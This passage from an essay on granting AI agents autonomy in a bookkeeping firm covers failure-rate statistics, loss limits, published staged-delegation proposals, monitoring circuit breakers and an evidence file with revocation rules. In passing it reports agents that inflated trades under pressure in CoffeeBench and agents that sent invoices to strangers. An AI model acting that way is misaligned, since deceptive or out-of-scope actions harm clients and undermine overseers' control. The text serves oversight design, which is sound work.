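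The firm can't get a trustworthy estimate of a very low failure rate from any of these replies, but it can avoid needing one by limiting the loss a failure can cause. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to depend on the system being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

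In the payments example, limiting the possible loss greatly reduces the evidence needed. With a possible loss of $20,000, the agents are worth using only if they fail in fewer than 2.5% of months. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 119 months without a failure, almost ten years. If the agents can pay only from an account that a person refills to $1,000 once a month, they are worth using if they fail in fewer than 31% of months, and nine months without a failure are enough to show this.

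A low limit also restricts what the agents can do. If a person still has to pay the larger bills and the agents save only $100 a month, they have to fail in fewer than 11% of months, and showing that takes 26 months without a failure. The limit also has to cover harm outside the account, such as the invoices that Bottleneck Labs' agents sent to strangers.

### Three published proposals

Few proposals describe how a firm should move from testing to delegation. The three below use different signs that a system is ready for more freedom.

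*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), recommends staged testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. At each stage, a firm should check whether several kinds of evidence agree, including simulations, records of real operation, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. This approach is sound because an error in a simulator is unlikely to appear in the firm's records too.

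The report covers organisations that control all of their agents, as the bookkeeping firm does. It focuses more on failures from limited ability than on deception, which fits most of the bookkeeping errors described so far. But the inflated trades in CoffeeBench came from capable agents under pressure, so a firm should include such pressure in its red teaming. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so their stages need a rule like the delegation condition.

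Pan and colleagues propose that a firm write a reliability case, a documented argument that the system is fit for its work, before giving the system more autonomy. They would limit early use to tasks that a person confirms and block irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real operation. This is the most cautious of the three proposals and the easiest for a small firm to apply.

They also show how easily a firm could see improvement where there is none. They analysed 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving car in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But the counts varied more from month to month than the simplest model allows, and correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, too large to distinguish the decline from zero. Cruise's decline of about 7%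 a month was still clear after the correction. Bookkeeping errors may also cluster, for example when one bad note affects a whole month, so three improving months are weak grounds for granting more autonomy.

Tomašev and colleagues want an agent's authority to grow with its reputation. Agents that had earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while those with a strong record would work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" would immediately withdraw its permissions. An agent that delegated part of its work could pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

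Their framework also requires the firm to delegate only tasks whose results it can verify. If a result is too subjective or too expensive to check, the delegator should divide the task until each part can be checked. This works for bank reconciliations but less well for the monthly close as a whole, because every part can pass its own check even when two parts rely on contradictory readings of the same contract.

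An agent's reputation, meaning its record from earlier jobs, is useful only if the agent stays the same, and by Pan and colleagues' standard much of that record lapses when the supplier changes the model. A hundred correct payments of $50 are also poor evidence that an agent will handle a $20,000 payment correctly, particularly if someone is trying to obtain the larger payment by fraud. A firm can therefore reasonably use reputation to choose between agents for small, reversible tasks, but it should keep its limits on serious losses even when an agent has a good score.

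### An evidence file for the bookkeepers

The bookkeeping firm can organize its file under Pan and colleagues' headings, which cover the intended function, the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the measures, the tests, the monitoring, and the limits of the evidence, along with the events that would make that evidence out of date. The firm settled most of these when it defined reliability. It should also record the version of every model and set of instructions, so that the owner can see which results still apply.

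The thresholds and results below are illustrative. The results describe the file after six months. Each degree of delegation also requires the evidence for the degrees above it.

| What the team may do | Evidence required | Result so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare entries for a person to approve | Three closes in a copy of the books, with no attempt to exceed its permissions | Three closes, no attempt | Yes |
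| Post routine entries without approval | At most 3 false claims in a random 300; a successful drill in reversing entries | 2 false claims; drill successful | Yes |
| Pay known suppliers from a $1,000 account | Nine months in which every payment it proposed was right | Six months, all right | Not yet |
| Close the month without a person's review | Twelve acceptable closes; 59 simulated years without a grave failure | Six closes; 1 failure in 59 years | No |
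| File tax returns or change suppliers' bank details | No feasible trial is enough | None | A person does it |

The first row describes assistance, and delegation begins with the second. If an auditor finds two false claims in a sample of 300, the 95% interval for the false-claim rate is about 0.1% to 2.4%, provided the sample covers enough documents to avoid clusters. The owner can accept this interval because an accountant can reverse a wrong entry at the next audit, but it would be far too wide for tax returns.

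The firm should also know why the error rate is low. If the team corrects few of the errors from its own past work in the fault-injection tests, the low rate depends on the analyst rarely making mistakes, and it could rise quickly if the mix of invoices changes. The owner should then keep the monthly audits even if the first few find nothing.

The calculation above gives a period of nine months for payments, assuming a $1,000 limit and a saving of $300 a month. During that period, the team proposes payments and a person approves them, so the firm collects evidence without risking the money. If the smaller payments save less than $300 a month, the firm has to extend the period.

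With no failures, the 59 simulated years would have shown that the chance of a grave failure is below 5% a year, which is roughly equivalent to the 3,000-week requirement. With one failure, the upper limit is about 8%, and the firm would have needed 93 years to support the original claim. It can't run 34 more years and treat the result as if it had planned 93 from the start, because a team with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this two-step test about 7.5% of the time, not 5%. The firm should have set the rule for extending the test before starting.

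The 59 years would also cost about $30,000 at CoffeeBench's prices, more than eight years of savings at $300 a month. A single small firm should probably stop at the third row and keep paying someone to review the close. If a supplier pays for the trial instead, it should give each customer the records and test on books like that customer's.

The file should also state when the team would lose its authority. If the supplier replaces a model, the team goes back to preparing entries for approval until it passes the retest. One payment to a wrong account stops all payments. For routine entries, the firm could audit 100 claims a month and require approval again if four or more are false. If the true error rate rose to 5%, this rule would catch it in the first month about 74% of the time. At an acceptable error rate of 1%, the rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months, so roughly one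 year in five would have at least one. The owner should therefore plan for someone to take over the approvals at short notice.
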